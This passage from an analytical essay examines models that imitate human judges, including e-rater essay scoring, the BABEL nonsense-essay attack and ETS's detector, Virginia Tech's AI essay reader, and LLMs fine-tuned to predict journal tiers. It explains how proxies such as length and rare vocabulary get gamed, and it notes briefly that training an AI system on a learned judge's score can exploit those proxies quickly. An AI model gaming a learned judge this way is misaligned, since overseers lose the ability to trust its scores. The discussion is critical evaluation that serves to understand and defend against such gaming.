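The network also learned from the radiologists. During training it had to predict their grade and 18 other features they score, as well as pain, which the researchers hoped would steer it towards medically meaningful parts of the image. Those features explained 73% of the variation in its pain predictions. Any new information must be in the other 27%, though some of that will be noise.

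If a network can recognise race from a knee X-ray, as Google Research found with chest X-rays, it could learn that Black patients report more pain and raise their scores accordingly. This could explain part of the result, because the gap would shrink even if the network had found nothing wrong with their knees. The researchers showed that the network predicted pain better than the grade did even within racial groups, so it had not learned race alone. They also found no sign that it relied on image artefacts or on the clinic where a patient had enrolled.

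The most useful check was to retrain the network without any Black patients, so that it could not learn a link between being Black and reporting pain. This version still reduced the gap by about a fifth, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Versions trained on equally large sets that included Black patients reduced it 4.9 times as much as the grade did. The researchers attribute the difference to more diverse training data, and they may be right, but some of it could come from the network recognising race. One-fifth is therefore the safer estimate of how much of the gap the network traced to the knee itself.

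The choice of label could affect who gets treatment. In a simulation, the researchers counted a knee as potentially eligible for replacement if the patient had severe pain and the X-ray showed severe disease. When they replaced the grade with the network's score and kept the total number of severe X-rays the same, the eligible share of Black patients' knees rose from 11% to 22%. Nobody has tested whether the additional patients would benefit from surgery.

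Ludwig and Mullainathan point out that the study also could not isolate the physical defects behind the network's predictions. Their own procedure might help. A generator would alter knee images to raise or lower the predicted pain, and radiologists would compare the resulting pairs. If the radiologists could name the difference, they could add it to their grading scale, and models later trained on their grades would learn it too.

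## Models of graders who score essays

People who write essays for an exam can learn what earns points and supply more of it, whereas an X-ray does not change to suit the model that analyses it. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation that runs the GRE, has used a program called e-rater to score essays since 1999. E-rater is an imitation model trained on graders' scores, usually on a scale from 1 to 6. ETS researchers and outside critics have both tried to fool it and published the results.

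### How e-rater turns an essay into a score

Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, describe a version with ten features.

| Feature | What the program measures |
|---|---|
| Grammar, usage, mechanics and style (four features) | Errors or faults of each kind, per word |
| Organisation | How close the essay comes to an introduction, three supported points and a conclusion |
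| Development | The average length of those parts |
| Vocabulary | How common the words are |
| Word length | Average number of letters |
| Content (two features) | How far the choice of words resembles that of earlier essays on the same question |

For the content features, the program gives more weight to words that are frequent in the essay and appear in few of the training essays. It then compares the weighted words with those in earlier essays at each of the six scores. One feature records which score's vocabulary the essay matches most closely, and the other records how closely it matches the highest-scoring essays.

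To get a score, e-rater puts all ten features on a common scale, multiplies each by a weight and adds them up. It then adjusts the total so that its scores have the same average and spread as a human grader's. The weights usually come from a regression on graders' scores, though experts can also set them by hand. In the regressions, organisation and development generally had the largest weights, while the two content features together had 15% of the weight on average.

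People who build essay-scoring programs have been open about using proxies. In 1995, Page and Petersen called the qualities a grader cares about "trins", for intrinsic variables, and the things a computer can measure "proxes", for approximations.

Length is the hardest proxy to keep out. Attali and Burstein designed the features to be mostly independent of it, for example by dividing the number of errors by the number of words. But they first add one to the number of errors, so that even an essay without errors has a nonzero rate. An error-free essay of 200 words then has a rate of 1 in 200, and one of 400 words gets a better score because its rate is 1 in 400.

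### What agreement with graders shows

Burstein and Chodorow's *Automated Essay Scoring for Nonnative English Speakers* reports that two graders agreed about 92% of the time, as did a grader and e-rater. That figure presumably counts scores one point apart as agreement. Scores in Attali and Burstein's data had a standard deviation of 1.31, and two graders who picked scores at random with that spread would be within a point of each other about 58% of the time. Kappas for exact agreement between graders were mostly between 0.3 and 0.4.

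E-rater kept up with the graders on this stricter measure as well. In nine of the ten groups of essays that Attali and Burstein studied, it agreed with the second grader at least as closely as the first grader did. (Elsewhere in the paper they say that it is theoretically impossible to beat the agreement between humans. As explained earlier, that is a mistake.)

They do not think this agreement is enough to validate a scoring program. A program that considers only an essay's length can match graders almost as well as graders match each other, and they write that "clearly, such a system is not valid."

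Their own tests support this. When they removed the two content features, agreement with the graders hardly changed. It also changed little when they replaced the regression weights with one fixed set for every group of essays, much as Dawes had found with equal weights. If many weightings agree with the graders about equally well, we cannot tell from agreement which is closest to what the graders had in mind. D'Amour and colleagues would call the task underspecified.

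The exception among the ten groups came from a task on the GMAT, a business school admissions test, that asks people to criticise a short argument. On that task, e-rater agreed with the second grader less than the first grader did. ETS found the same pattern on the GRE, where e-rater matched graders as well as they matched each other on essays about a general issue, but slightly less well on essays that analysed an argument. This is what one would expect if graders were responding to reasoning that the features did not capture. Removing the content features lowered e-rater's kappa on the GMAT task only from 0.32 to 0.31, so those features were not measuring much of the reasoning.

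Graders may also contribute to the high agreement. The National Council of Teachers of English complains in *Machine Scoring Fails the Test* that programs match graders because testing organisations train graders to score like programs, for instance by telling them to ignore whether the facts are right. ETS concedes that researchers know little about how graders think, and that this could undermine confidence in scores from programs that emulate them.

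### Experts who tried to fool it

ETS had tested an earlier version of e-rater by inviting people to trick it. In *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues asked specialists in writing, linguistics, language testing and software to write essays that e-rater would score higher or lower than they deserved. Trained graders then scored the same essays.

The experts were much better at getting undeserved high scores than undeserved low ones. Wendler and Bridgeman (2014), in *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test*, report that of the 30 essays meant to score too high, e-rater scored 26 above the graders' marks. Of the 24 meant to score too low, it scored only 10 below the graders' marks, and some of those would have come out lower by chance.

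The most effective trick was to write a few paragraphs and repeat them, either exactly or with a slightly different first sentence each time. NCTE adds that some essays got a 6 from e-rater but very low scores from graders by using key phrases from the question and agreeing with its argument instead of analysing it. Essays that scored lower than they deserved had subtle transitions between ideas or frequent literary allusions.

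Graders were within a point of each other on 92% of these essays, but e-rater was within a point of the graders on only 65%. That is not much better than the 58% calculated above for random scores, although the scores of these essays may have had a different spread. E-rater's agreement with graders on ordinary essays was therefore a poor predictor of its agreement on essays written to exploit it.

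Powers and colleagues concluded that high-stakes tests should not rely on e-rater alone. ETS changed later versions to detect essays with repeated paragraphs and send them to human graders. This blocks one trick, but it does not enable e-rater to judge whether an argument is sound.

### BABEL and the ETS detector

Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, automated the attack. In 2014 he presented the BABEL generator, a program that turns up to three keywords into a grammatical but meaningless essay. According to Business Insider's *This Software Can Write A Grade-A College Paper In Less Than A Second*, he demonstrated it on MY Access!, a tutoring program with a different scoring engine.

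Perelman then tried it on e-rater, and *BABEL Generator* reports the scores for 38 essays, half for the GRE's issue task and half for its argument task. He concludes from the scores that e-rater uses almost the same method for both, although the argument task requires something quite different. E-rater rejected one issue essay as off topic, with a warning that it was too long to score accurately.

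ETS confirmed the weakness on a much larger scale. For *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018), Cahill, Chodorow and Flor generated 106,239 BABEL essays answering 100 questions from three tests. One essay, about snow and holidays, includes the sentence "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?" The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of the essays a 4 or 5 out of 6 and flagged none of them. A 2016 version with a new coherence feature gave many of them a 3 on some tasks, but Cahill and colleagues say this was still much too high.

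They attribute this to e-rater adding up the values of its features without checking whether those values are plausible. BABEL essays used such rare words that their values on the vocabulary feature did not overlap at all with those of essays by real test-takers. A person would find this suspicious, but a weighted sum keeps adding points as the vocabulary gets rarer. In the training essays, better writers had used rarer words, and presumably nobody had used them to this extent, so the regression had no data from which to learn a limit.

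Cahill and colleagues therefore trained a separate classifier, a random forest, to recognise BABEL essays. It used the same features as e-rater, and the real essays in its training data had similar e-rater scores to the BABEL ones. It made no mistakes on 41,260 new essays. They also ran it on 434,656 essays from real tests to see whether it would flag honest writers. Their detailed results list 90 flagged essays, or about one in 4,800. Their summary gives the number as 76, but that covers just one of the five tasks. Graders had given all but one of the 90 a score of 1 or less.

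In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman replies that the detector "solves a problem that does not exist", because he built BABEL for research and no student could use it in an exam. He argues that students could put the same proxies into any essay, however incoherent. NEPC, an education policy centre, accuses ETS of trying to catch the people who exposed the problem when it should have been fixing the scoring.

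I think the criticism is mostly right about the detector, but Cahill and colleagues concede much of it. They write that students are unlikely to produce anything like a BABEL essay, that developers tend to respond to one trick at a time, and that better features are perhaps more important. They also tried a more general approach, measuring how closely the words in an essay are related in meaning. On four of the five tasks, the most cohesive BABEL essays were only as cohesive as the least cohesive real ones. On the fifth, which asks students to compare two sources, the two kinds of essay overlapped much more. Cohesion is a better proxy than rare vocabulary, but an essay that repeated one sensible paragraph ten times would presumably still do well on it.

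### What ordinary test-takers can do

A student can memorise a list of impressive words, though few could write like BABEL. Cahill and colleagues describe an experiment by Bejar and others, who replaced up to 5% of the words in real GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80% and 90% of the e-rater scores did not change. This is good evidence that using a few more impressive words, without other changes, does not help much.

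Padding an essay may work better, because length is related to so many of the features. In honest essays, length is a sign of skill, since people who write well under time pressure also tend to write more. It becomes a less reliable sign when people write more in order to score well.

A simple model shows when this matters. Let k be a writer's skill and g the number of points the writer gains by playing to the engine, so that the score is k + g. If the essays used for training came from people who did not know how the engine worked, g is zero for all of them, and the score measures skill perfectly. If everyone later learns the same tricks and gains the same g, scores rise but the ranking stays the same. The damage comes when some people know the tricks and others do not. If g varies as much as k and is unrelated to it, the correlation between score and skill falls to 1/√2, or about 0.71.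 (Training an AI system on the score of a learned judge can raise g much faster than any student could.)

This makes unequal coaching a fairness problem, and ETS's own data contain a hint of it. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali compared e-rater's scores with graders' scores by sex, ethnicity and country. Wendler and Bridgeman report that the averages were almost identical for most groups. The exception was mainland China, where test-takers got much higher scores from e-rater than from graders. In a related evaluation, the gap was more than half a standard deviation.

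Bridgeman and colleagues found no such gap in other Asian countries, or even in Taiwan, where people speak the same language, so the writers' first language is unlikely to be the cause. The cause could be how people prepared for the test. ETS was already rewording its questions because some test-takers were memorising answers, and a memorised passage can add length without much relevance. But this is speculation, and the comparison doesn't show that preparation was responsible.

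Ramineni, Williamson and Weng (2014), in *Understanding Average Score Differences Between e-rater and Humans for Demographic-Based Groups*, looked for causes in the scoring and suggested that e-rater penalised grammatical errors less than graders did, gave too much credit for length and sometimes gave too little for content. These faults affect everyone's essays, but they shift a group's average only if, for example, its members write unusually long essays or make more grammatical errors. An engine can therefore agree closely with graders overall and still score one large group too high or too low.

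### A human grader beside the engine

ETS's main defence is that e-rater does not decide anyone's GRE score. Under what ETS calls the check score model, one person and e-rater each grade the essay. If their scores match, the human score stands. Otherwise, a second person grades the essay, and the final score is the average of the two human scores. If those differ by more than a point, the essay gets a further reading. ETS chose this model over averaging the human and machine scores because of the gap between them for mainland China.

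Pairing e-rater with a human grader works quite well against the nonsense essays that BABEL generates. The human would give the essay a very low score, e-rater would give it a 4 or 5, and the disagreement would bring in another grader. The pairing works less well against an essay that also fools some human graders.

Suppose that a fluent but empty essay deserves a 3, that half of graders give it a 3 and the other half a 4, and that e-rater gives it a 4. If the first grader gives it a 4, the score matches e-rater's and stands. If the first grader gives it a 3, a second grader reads it and the final score is 3 or 3.5. The average result is 3.625, compared with 3.5 if two people had graded every essay and 3.75 if ETS had averaged the human and machine scores. So in this example, the check score model halves e-rater's influence compared with averaging but does not remove it, even though only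 the human scores count toward the final score.

ETS also argues that graders are a flawed benchmark because they get tired and their standards drift. Attali and Burstein compared scores on two essays by each of almost 2,000 schoolchildren. E-rater's scores for the two essays had a correlation of 0.59, about the same as the 0.58 for the average of two graders. After allowing for noise, Attali and Burstein estimated that e-rater and graders would rank the pupils almost identically.

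This is a strong result for ordinary use, and similar to Goldberg's finding that a model can be more consistent than the clinician it imitates. But it does not answer the objection about argument, because children who argue well probably also spell well and write more. The result shows that the proxies were correlated with the criterion in those essays. *Stumping e-rater* and BABEL tested what happens when that correlation fails.

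Evidence from outside the exam room is less favourable to e-rater. A study of about 1,700 prospective graduate students compared their essay scores with course writing samples, grades and other signs of writing ability. Wendler and Bridgeman emphasise that one grader plus e-rater did almost as well as two graders, while NCTE, summarising the same research, emphasises that e-rater alone did worse than graders and that neither did very well. Together, these findings make a reasonable case for using e-rater only as a check.

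### Essays written by language models

*Detection of AI-generated Essays in Writing Assessments* (2023) notes that five years earlier even untrained readers could recognise a machine-written essay. Language models now write essays that are coherent as well as grammatical, so a student who submits one can do well on most of the features a scoring engine uses without knowing what they are.

Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *AI-generated Essays*, examined essays from several popular language models. The team, most of whom work at ETS, found limitations in e-rater when AI had written or heavily influenced an essay, and they recommend developing new features to capture deeper thinking. Language models have improved much since 2024, which probably makes e-rater's surface features even less informative.

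In the 2006 version, grammar, organisation, vocabulary and the other non-content features carry about 85% of the weight. If a set of AI-written essays all did equally well on these features, the engine could tell good essays from bad ones only by two measures of word choice. The same thing happens in the worked example at the start, where every new proposal had the tidy list of experiments.

A detector for essays written by a language model is harder to build than the one for BABEL, because no student writes like BABEL, whereas a language model can write much like a good student. A detector also doesn't measure how good an essay is. In an exam, it may be enough to know that a student did not write the essay. But if the rules allow some help from AI, someone still has to decide whether the essay is any good.

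The check score model helps only if graders notice a weakness that the engine misses. They would almost certainly notice that a BABEL essay is nonsense. A polished essay with a weak argument is more likely to get the same generous score from both the grader and the engine, in which case nobody reads it again.

### Virginia Tech's essay reader

In 2025 Virginia Tech began using a language model to score the short essays in its application. Until then, two people scored each of an applicant's four essays from 1 to 12, and a third person read an essay if the two scores differed by more than four points. According to Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025), one person and the model now score each essay, and a second person reads it if the two scores differ by more than two points.

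The university insists that the model only confirms a human score and that admissions staff make all the decisions. Fortune (2025) reports that the university spent three years developing the system, and that several other colleges are interested but worried about a backlash.

College admissions news published by COWC quotes Juan Espinoza, who leads the university's admissions, as saying that the AI "has been trained on the last few admission cycles" to identify key patterns in the answers. The labels were therefore probably past readers' scores, but the university's own account does not confirm this. In explaining how it developed the model, the university says only that its researchers trained it, tested it rigorously for accuracy and fairness, and validated it.

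Virginia Tech's arrangement resembles the GRE's but allows a larger disagreement before a second person reads the essay. For the GRE, ETS calls in a second human grader whenever the rounded machine score differs from the human score on a six-point scale. At Virginia Tech, an essay with a 7 from the reader and a 9 from the model gets no second reading. The university says that lowering the limit from four points to two improves accuracy, and it might. But the old limit applied to two people who had both read the essay, while the new one determines whether a second person reads it at all.

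Applicants also have far more room to adapt than people taking the GRE. In the exams that Cahill and colleagues studied, students wrote under a time limit and without a spellchecker. University applicants write at home, with as much time and help as they can get. They can ask a language model to write an answer, or to score their drafts and suggest changes until the score stops rising. If the language model scores essays much as the university's model does, they are practising on a close substitute for it.

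Readers' scores from the last few years may already include essays written with AI, so the model might have learned how readers respond to some of them, but it could not have learned from tricks that applicants adopt later. The university says its researchers will keep monitoring the system. A useful check would be to have a second person score a random sample of essays on which the reader and the model agreed, without seeing either score. If that person regularly gave lower scores to polished answers, the university would know that the reader and the model were making the same mistake.

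## Models of journals and funders that select research

Testing organisations train essay graders to follow a scoring guide. Reviewers for journals and research funders get looser instructions and agree with each other much less. *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) cites an analysis of 48 studies of peer review, which put agreement between reviewers at a kappa of 0.17. At that level, two reviewers who each approved half the papers would agree 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% if they decided by tossing coins.

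Most researchers in a field accept a rough order of prestige among its journals, and this order builds up from thousands of decisions. Gong and colleagues trained language models to predict the prestige of the journal each paper had appeared in. The study began with management and economics, and an expanded version, *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, covers eight fields.

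Which journal publishes a paper depends on more than the reviewers' opinions. Authors choose where to submit, partly by topic. If a journal turns them down, they usually try a less prestigious one, and the journal that finally accepts the paper often asks for changes first. Papers that no journal accepts are missing from the data, so the models are never trained on the ideas that most need to be filtered out.

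### Research pitches and journal tiers

Experts in each field sorted its journals into exceptional, strong, fair and limited tiers. In management, for example, the *Academy of Management Journal* is exceptional and the *Journal of Managerial Psychology* is limited. A language model turned articles from these journals into one-paragraph research pitches of 120 to 150 words. Each pitch gives the research question, the gap in earlier work, the approach and the claimed contribution, but leaves out the findings, the authors and the journal. The label for each pitch was its journal's tier.

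The eight fields are management, economics, business and finance, communication, political science, psychology, public administration, and sociology. The training sets ranged from 2,094 pitches in sociology to 5,593 in economics. The test sets had 120 pitches in management and 200 in each of the other fields, with a quarter from each tier, so random guessing would score 25%.

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing language model on new examples. Here each example paired a pitch with the name of its tier, and training made the model more likely to produce that name. To classify a new pitch, the model gives each of the four tier names a probability and picks the most probable one. Gong and colleagues fine-tuned three models separately for each field, and a fourth, GPT-4.1, for management only. The best model's accuracy ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

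### Comparison with journal editors

Management was the only field in which people judged the same pitches. Gong and colleagues recruited 48 editors and editorial board members of leading journals, and 174 junior researchers.

| Judge of the management pitches | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best fine-tuned model | 59.2% |
| Majority vote of editors and board members | 41.6% |
| Majority vote of junior researchers | 40.8% |
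| Average of 11 leading models, March 2026 | 31.1% |
| Guessing | 25% |

The majority votes exclude tied pitches, which for the editors were 31 of the 120. On the other 89, two fine-tuned models working together scored 62.9%, so the choice of pitches does not explain the gap.

However, the editors and the model did different tasks. The survey asked editors to rate the quality of each idea, and Gong and colleagues counted a rating as correct if it matched the tier of the journal. The model had trained on 4,479 pitches labelled with the correct tier, while the editors had no practice. Feedback made Ludwig and Mullainathan's online workers much better at guessing, and editors might improve too if they practised on a hundred pitches and saw the answers.

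Editors also normally read the whole paper. Much of their skill presumably lies in noticing when a study can't support its conclusion, which nobody can do from a pitch that lacks detailed methods or results. This may be why the editors did hardly better than the junior researchers, and why their accuracy was unrelated to their seniority, confidence or familiarity with the topic.

The editors' agreement on the exact tier was very low, with a kappa of 0.047. They agreed more on the rough order of the pitches (0.307 on a similar scale), so they partly agreed about which ideas were better but drew the lines between tiers in different places. A model trained on the labels learns where those lines are.

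The language models without fine-tuning had a similar problem. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in the "strong" tier, and six of the 11 models never used the "limited" tier. But when Gong and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 two pitches at a time, it picked the one from the higher tier in 76.0% of 300 pairs before fine-tuning and 84.3% after.

By a rough calculation, about half of GPT-4.1's improvement from fine-tuning could have come from learning where the tiers begin and end. Suppose that a model gives every pitch a score, that the scores in each tier follow a bell curve, and that the four curves are evenly spaced. For the model to get 76.0% of pairs right, with the pairs spread evenly over the six combinations of tiers, the curves have to be about 0.63 standard deviations apart. With the best possible dividing lines, those scores would put about 44% of pitches in the right tier, so a GPT-4.1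 that knew the lines would have matched the editors without fine-tuning. It scored 32.5% before fine-tuning and 55.0% afterwards. The same calculation predicts 53% for the fine-tuned version, so it seems reasonable.

The other half is a real improvement in ordering the pitches, but the model may not have achieved it the way an editor would. The editors' majority was right on 24 (43%) of the 56 pitches that the pair of fine-tuned models classified correctly, and on 13 (39%) of the 33 that the models got wrong. If the models and the editors had responded to the same qualities, pitches that were easy for one should have been easier for the other. With only 89 pitches, though, a moderate overlap could have gone undetected.

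Gong and colleagues see this as a reason to combine models and editors, because at least one of them was right on 77.5% of the pitches. But to reach that accuracy, someone would have to know which of them to trust on each pitch. By the same measure, even pairing the models with random guesses would raise their figure from 63% to about 72%.

### Clues to the journal

Gong and colleagues accept that the quality of an idea does not fully determine where it is published. A good idea can end up in a minor journal because the study testing it was poor, and careful methods can get a modest idea into a top journal. Even a perfect judge of ideas would therefore get many labels wrong.

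The highest scores look suspicious. In psychology, the best model identified the right tier for 85.5% of pitches without seeing any results. If execution and luck matter as much as the low agreement between reviewers suggests, a model probably couldn't score this high by judging the ideas alone, but it could by recognising the journal.

Gong and colleagues attribute the psychology result to the field's uniform conventions, such as structured abstracts and explicit hypotheses. But their extraction model rewrote every article as a single paragraph, which should have removed most of the formatting. Topic is a simpler explanation, because many journals in the psychology set specialise. A pitch about environmental attitudes probably comes from the *Journal of Environmental Psychology*, which is in the "strong" tier. One about ageing or happiness probably comes from a "fair" journal, and one about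 religion or infancy from a "limited" one. Three of the eight journals in the top two tiers mostly publish reviews of other research, which are also easy to recognise.

A model that judges the quality of economics pitches should find the two middle tiers hardest to identify, because it can mistake a pitch for the tier above or the tier below. But the best economics model was right 37 of the 38 times it answered "fair". The "fair" journals include ones on health, population, economic history and emerging markets. When the model answered "strong", it was right less than half the time. The "strong" tier also contains some specialist journals, but it includes several general ones, which cover many of the same subjects as the top five.

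Study design and theory could also reveal the journal. One of Gong and colleagues' example pitches describes a two-by-two experiment and another a three-wave survey of employees and their partners, although they say the pitches omit detailed methods. *Academy of Management Review*, which is in the top tier ("exceptional"), publishes theory rather than new data, so a management pitch that mentions no survey or experiment is more likely to belong in that tier. The extraction model also had instructions to keep the authors' exact terms and level of theoretical sophistication. These were meant to stop it from improving weak ideas, but they also preserved any vocabulary typical of a journal.

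Gong and colleagues tested the management models on the other seven fields. A model that had learned to recognise good ideas in general should do fairly well in a neighbouring field, but one that had learned which topics go with which journals should not. The table gives the accuracy of three versions of one of the models, Qwen3-30B.

| Field | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on management | Fine-tuned on the field itself |
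|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 31.5% | 30.0% | 85.5% |
| Economics | 25.5% | 38.0% | 69.5% |
| Communication | 31.5% | 29.0% | 67.5% |
| Sociology | 28.0% | 38.5% | 65.5% |
| Political science | 24.5% | 41.0% | 58.5% |
| Public administration | 23.5% | 25.0% | 55.0% |
| Business and finance | 28.5% | 31.5% | 53.5% |

Training on a field's own pitches raised accuracy by 37 points on average, while training on management pitches raised it by about six. In psychology, where the model did best after training on the field itself, management training did not help. Most of what the models learned was therefore specific to one field. They may have learned each field's topics, or its standards for judging ideas, which may differ between fields. The gains from management training in political science, economics and sociology suggest that something also carries over, possibly a general sense of what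 makes a question important.

Management is a better test of judgement than psychology or economics, because several of its top journals cover the whole field. Even in management, a pitch's topic may help a model guess its tier. For example, a pitch about leadership could well come from *The Leadership Quarterly*, which is in the "fair" tier. But when Gong and colleagues tried a prompt that defined the tiers by well-known lists of journals, the untrained models listed journals, matched each pitch to one by style and topic, and did only about as well as with the ordinary prompt. So either topic reveals little about tier in management, or general knowledge of the journals is not enough to use it.

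A more direct test would be to train a model on some of the journals in each tier and test it on pitches from the rest. A model that had learned what makes an idea "exceptional" should still recognise exceptional pitches from the unseen journals, while the accuracy of one that had learned to recognise journals should fall towards chance.

### The case against surface cues

Gong and colleagues offer two arguments that the models learned more than surface cues. For the first, they cut each management pitch to between 40 and 60 words, which removed most of the theoretical framing and claims about the contribution. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, still above that of the editors' majority vote on the full pitches. They conclude that the model had learned to evaluate the idea itself.

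The test makes it less likely that GPT-4.1 relied mainly on persuasive framing, but the short versions still include the topic. One of them, for example, describes a study of how listing video gaming on a CV affects an applicant's chances, compared with listing team sports. Anyone who could guess the journal from the long version could probably guess it from the short one.

The shorter pitches also changed the kind of mistakes GPT-4.1 made. It recognised 83.3% of the "limited" pitches, up from 60.0%, but fewer of the "exceptional" and "strong" ones. Gong and colleagues interpret this as caution when the model has less information. It could also mean the model treated thin framing as a sign of a weak idea, which would make framing one of its cues after all.

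On the same short pitches, the accuracy of a smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano, fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, barely above the 30.8% it scored without fine-tuning. On the full pitches, it had been slightly more accurate than GPT-4.1. This looks like underspecification. Gong and colleagues attribute the difference to size, and say that what a larger model learns still works when the pitches are shortened. They may be right, but a developer who had seen only the results on the full pitches would have chosen the smaller model, which is also cheaper.

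The second argument is that if surface cues were enough, models without fine-tuning would beat chance, and they barely do. But their low scores are to be expected whether fine-tuning teaches judgement or cues, because a model can use a cue only after learning what it indicates. Zech's pneumonia network would also have been at chance before training, because it had not yet learned which hospital had more pneumonia. Similarly, a language model without fine-tuning can identify a pitch as insurance mathematics without having learned that the experts put the *ASTIN Bulletin*, an actuarial journal, in the "limited" tier.

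The untrained models also beat chance easily on pairs, where GPT-4.1 scored 76.0%. A model could pick the better pitch by recognising the better idea, so this result isn't evidence that surface cues are enough, even though the argument's logic implies that it is. But the result does mean that the argument can't rule cues out.

Gong and colleagues also trained models to reason step by step before naming a tier, and rewarded them for correct answers. These models scored 40.3%, well below the ones that learned from examples alone. Gong and colleagues interpret this as evidence that taste is tacit and that deliberation interferes with it. But thinking hard about whether an idea is original would also not help much if the label depended largely on the journal's subject, so this result does not distinguish the two explanations either.

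### Old decisions and confident predictions

A model used to filter new ideas may go out of date as fashions in research change. To test how quickly this happens, the researchers trained Qwen3-30B on 3,368 management pitches from 2015–2020 and tested it on the same recent pitches as before. It scored 46.7%, compared with 58.3% for the version trained on pitches from 2020–2025. The version trained on older pitches also labelled about 50% more pitches "exceptional" than it should have.

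Gong and colleagues conclude that standards have risen while the underlying signal has stayed much the same. This is plausible, because top journals have become more selective. But researchers who want to publish in top journals also copy the papers published there. If the framing and theories of top papers in 2017 had spread to ordinary papers by 2025, a model that relied on them would make the same mistake of rating ordinary papers too highly. The older training set was also about a quarter smaller, which may explain some of the drop.

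The study proposes acting directly on the model's confident predictions and sending the rest to people. In management, one model was right on all 12 pitches in its most confident tenth, though with so few pitches the 95% confidence interval goes down to about 74%. Across all the fields and models, accuracy in the most confident tenth averaged 94.6%, but in political science one model was right on only 75% of its most confident tenth.

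Measured against the labels, the models could still be useful for screening. The best management model classified 16 pitches as "limited", and 14 of them had that label. A journal that used it to reject such pitches would screen out almost half of the "limited" ones and lose two from higher tiers.

A model's confidence reflects how well it can predict the label, by whatever means. A skin-cancer classifier that relies on surgical ink will be most confident about the pictures with ink on them. If the pitch models work partly by recognising journals, they will be most confident when the topic points clearly to one journal. Acting on confident predictions could then mean rejecting ideas because they are about religion or agriculture, and sending people only the ideas whose topics don't point to a journal. In psychology, where topics may be most informative, 98% of the more confident half of Qwen3-30B's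 predictions were correct.

Gong and colleagues also suggest trusting the models when all four agree. In management, all four agreed on 51 of the 120 pitches and were right about roughly 71% of those. Pairs of models agreed with kappas of 0.50 to 0.60, far above the editors' 0.047, and the researchers take this as evidence that the models had learned the same evaluative signal. But all four were trained on the same labels, so they would also have learned the same proxies.

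The researchers acknowledge that journal decisions are an imperfect measure of quality, and that the system favours incremental work and established methods. They then argue that where nobody can verify quality, taste means the long-run consensus of institutions. If so, the models have taste by definition, and a small language model has more of it than the editors do. But a funder choosing which untested ideas to support still needs to know whether they would work out, and a journal's tier does not show that. Other researchers have instead trained a judge on citations, which at least measure something that happens after publication.

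### Judging papers by their appearance

An earlier model was designed to use only superficial cues. In 2018, computer vision conferences were receiving far more papers than they could easily review. In *Deep Paper Gestalt*, Huang (2018) trained an image classifier to predict whether a paper should be accepted, based only on the appearance of its pages. The training data, from 2013 to 2017, included papers from two leading conferences as good examples and papers from their workshops as bad ones.

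The classifier correctly classified 92% of papers from a 2018 conference. With a more cautious threshold, it could reject half of the bad papers while wrongly rejecting 0.4% of the good ones. Huang proposed using it as a filter before human review. If a conference had 1,000 submissions, of which 250 deserved acceptance, the filter would reject 375 bad papers and one good one.

Few human screeners could do that well, but workshop papers are not the same as rejected submissions. Conferences don't normally publish the papers they turn down, which is another selective labels problem. A rejected paper could look much like an accepted one, since its authors may have spent months on the figures in the hope of getting into the main conference.

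*PaperScorer* (2026), a more recent study of acceptance prediction, points out that Huang's evidence mixed visual presentation with clues to the authors and the venue, so the classifier was not rewarding appearance alone. The study's own tests suggest that appearance does help to predict acceptance, but the text on the page images was still readable, so the tests cannot separate the effect of appearance from that of the text.

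Careful authors probably make better figures and do better research, so a paper's appearance would be a reasonable proxy for its quality as long as nobody optimised it. Huang also provided tools that show authors which parts of a page look weak, and a tool that turns the image of a bad paper into the image of a good one. They were meant to help authors present their work, but an author could use them to get past the filter without changing the research.

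Later models that predict acceptance use the paper's text. *PaperScorer* was most accurate, and most confident, on papers that reviewers rated very high or very low, and its accuracy dropped sharply on papers rated just below the middle. This limits its usefulness, because reviewers need little help with papers at the extremes.

*Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) tested whether predictors that rank papers similarly also respond similarly to edits. DeepReviewer, a model that reviews papers, and one released acceptance predictor ranked 300 papers in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.53. The study then edited individual paragraphs in 198 papers and found almost no agreement between the changes in the two models' scores (−0.01).

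This contrastive test, of the kind Bharadwaj and colleagues used on reward models, suggests that two models can reach similar rankings for different reasons. However, the study's check on the method failed. Scrambling a paragraph should have affected both scores similarly, but it did not, even though two released predictors agreed to some extent on the scrambled paragraphs. DeepReviewer's score may therefore respond differently from the other model's to edits of any kind, and the result needs repeating with a check that works.

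Developers have also begun to use models of reviewers to score machine-generated research ideas. SPARK, for example, generates ideas and scores them with JUDGE, a model trained on public peer reviews. Those reviews discuss finished papers written by people, so JUDGE has to apply what it learned to shorter text in a different style. Reviewers also write much of their reviews about experiments and results, which a new idea does not have yet. To test whether JUDGE's scores are valid for machine-generated ideas, experts would have to rate some of the ideas without seeing the scores. The TASTE benchmark takes this approach with safety research proposals.

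### Grant proposals at the "la Caixa" Foundation

The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona has used a model of this kind on real applicants. The Foundation distributes €145 million a year for research, according to the news service Science|Business. Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024), several of whom work for the Foundation, describe the pilot in *AI-assisted pre-screening of biomedical research proposals*. Before peer review, an algorithm screens for immature proposals and suggests to a human overseer which ones to remove.

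The most detailed figures come from Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, a short summary of a news article in *Nature*. The Foundation used three algorithms, trained on successful past applications, to identify biomedical proposals with a low chance of selection. In one round, the algorithms flagged 122 of 714 applications. Two human reviewers reinstated 46 of these and rejected the other 76. The remaining 638 went to specialist reviewers, and 34 of them won funding.

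The algorithms are meant to judge whether a proposal is mature enough to review, but their training data recorded which proposals had won. Only about 5% of applicants win, so most of the losing proposals must have been mature enough to review. If the algorithms learned only from winners, they measure how closely a proposal resembles past winners, much as Amazon's tool may have done with CVs. They could then rate a proposal as immature because its topic is unusual.

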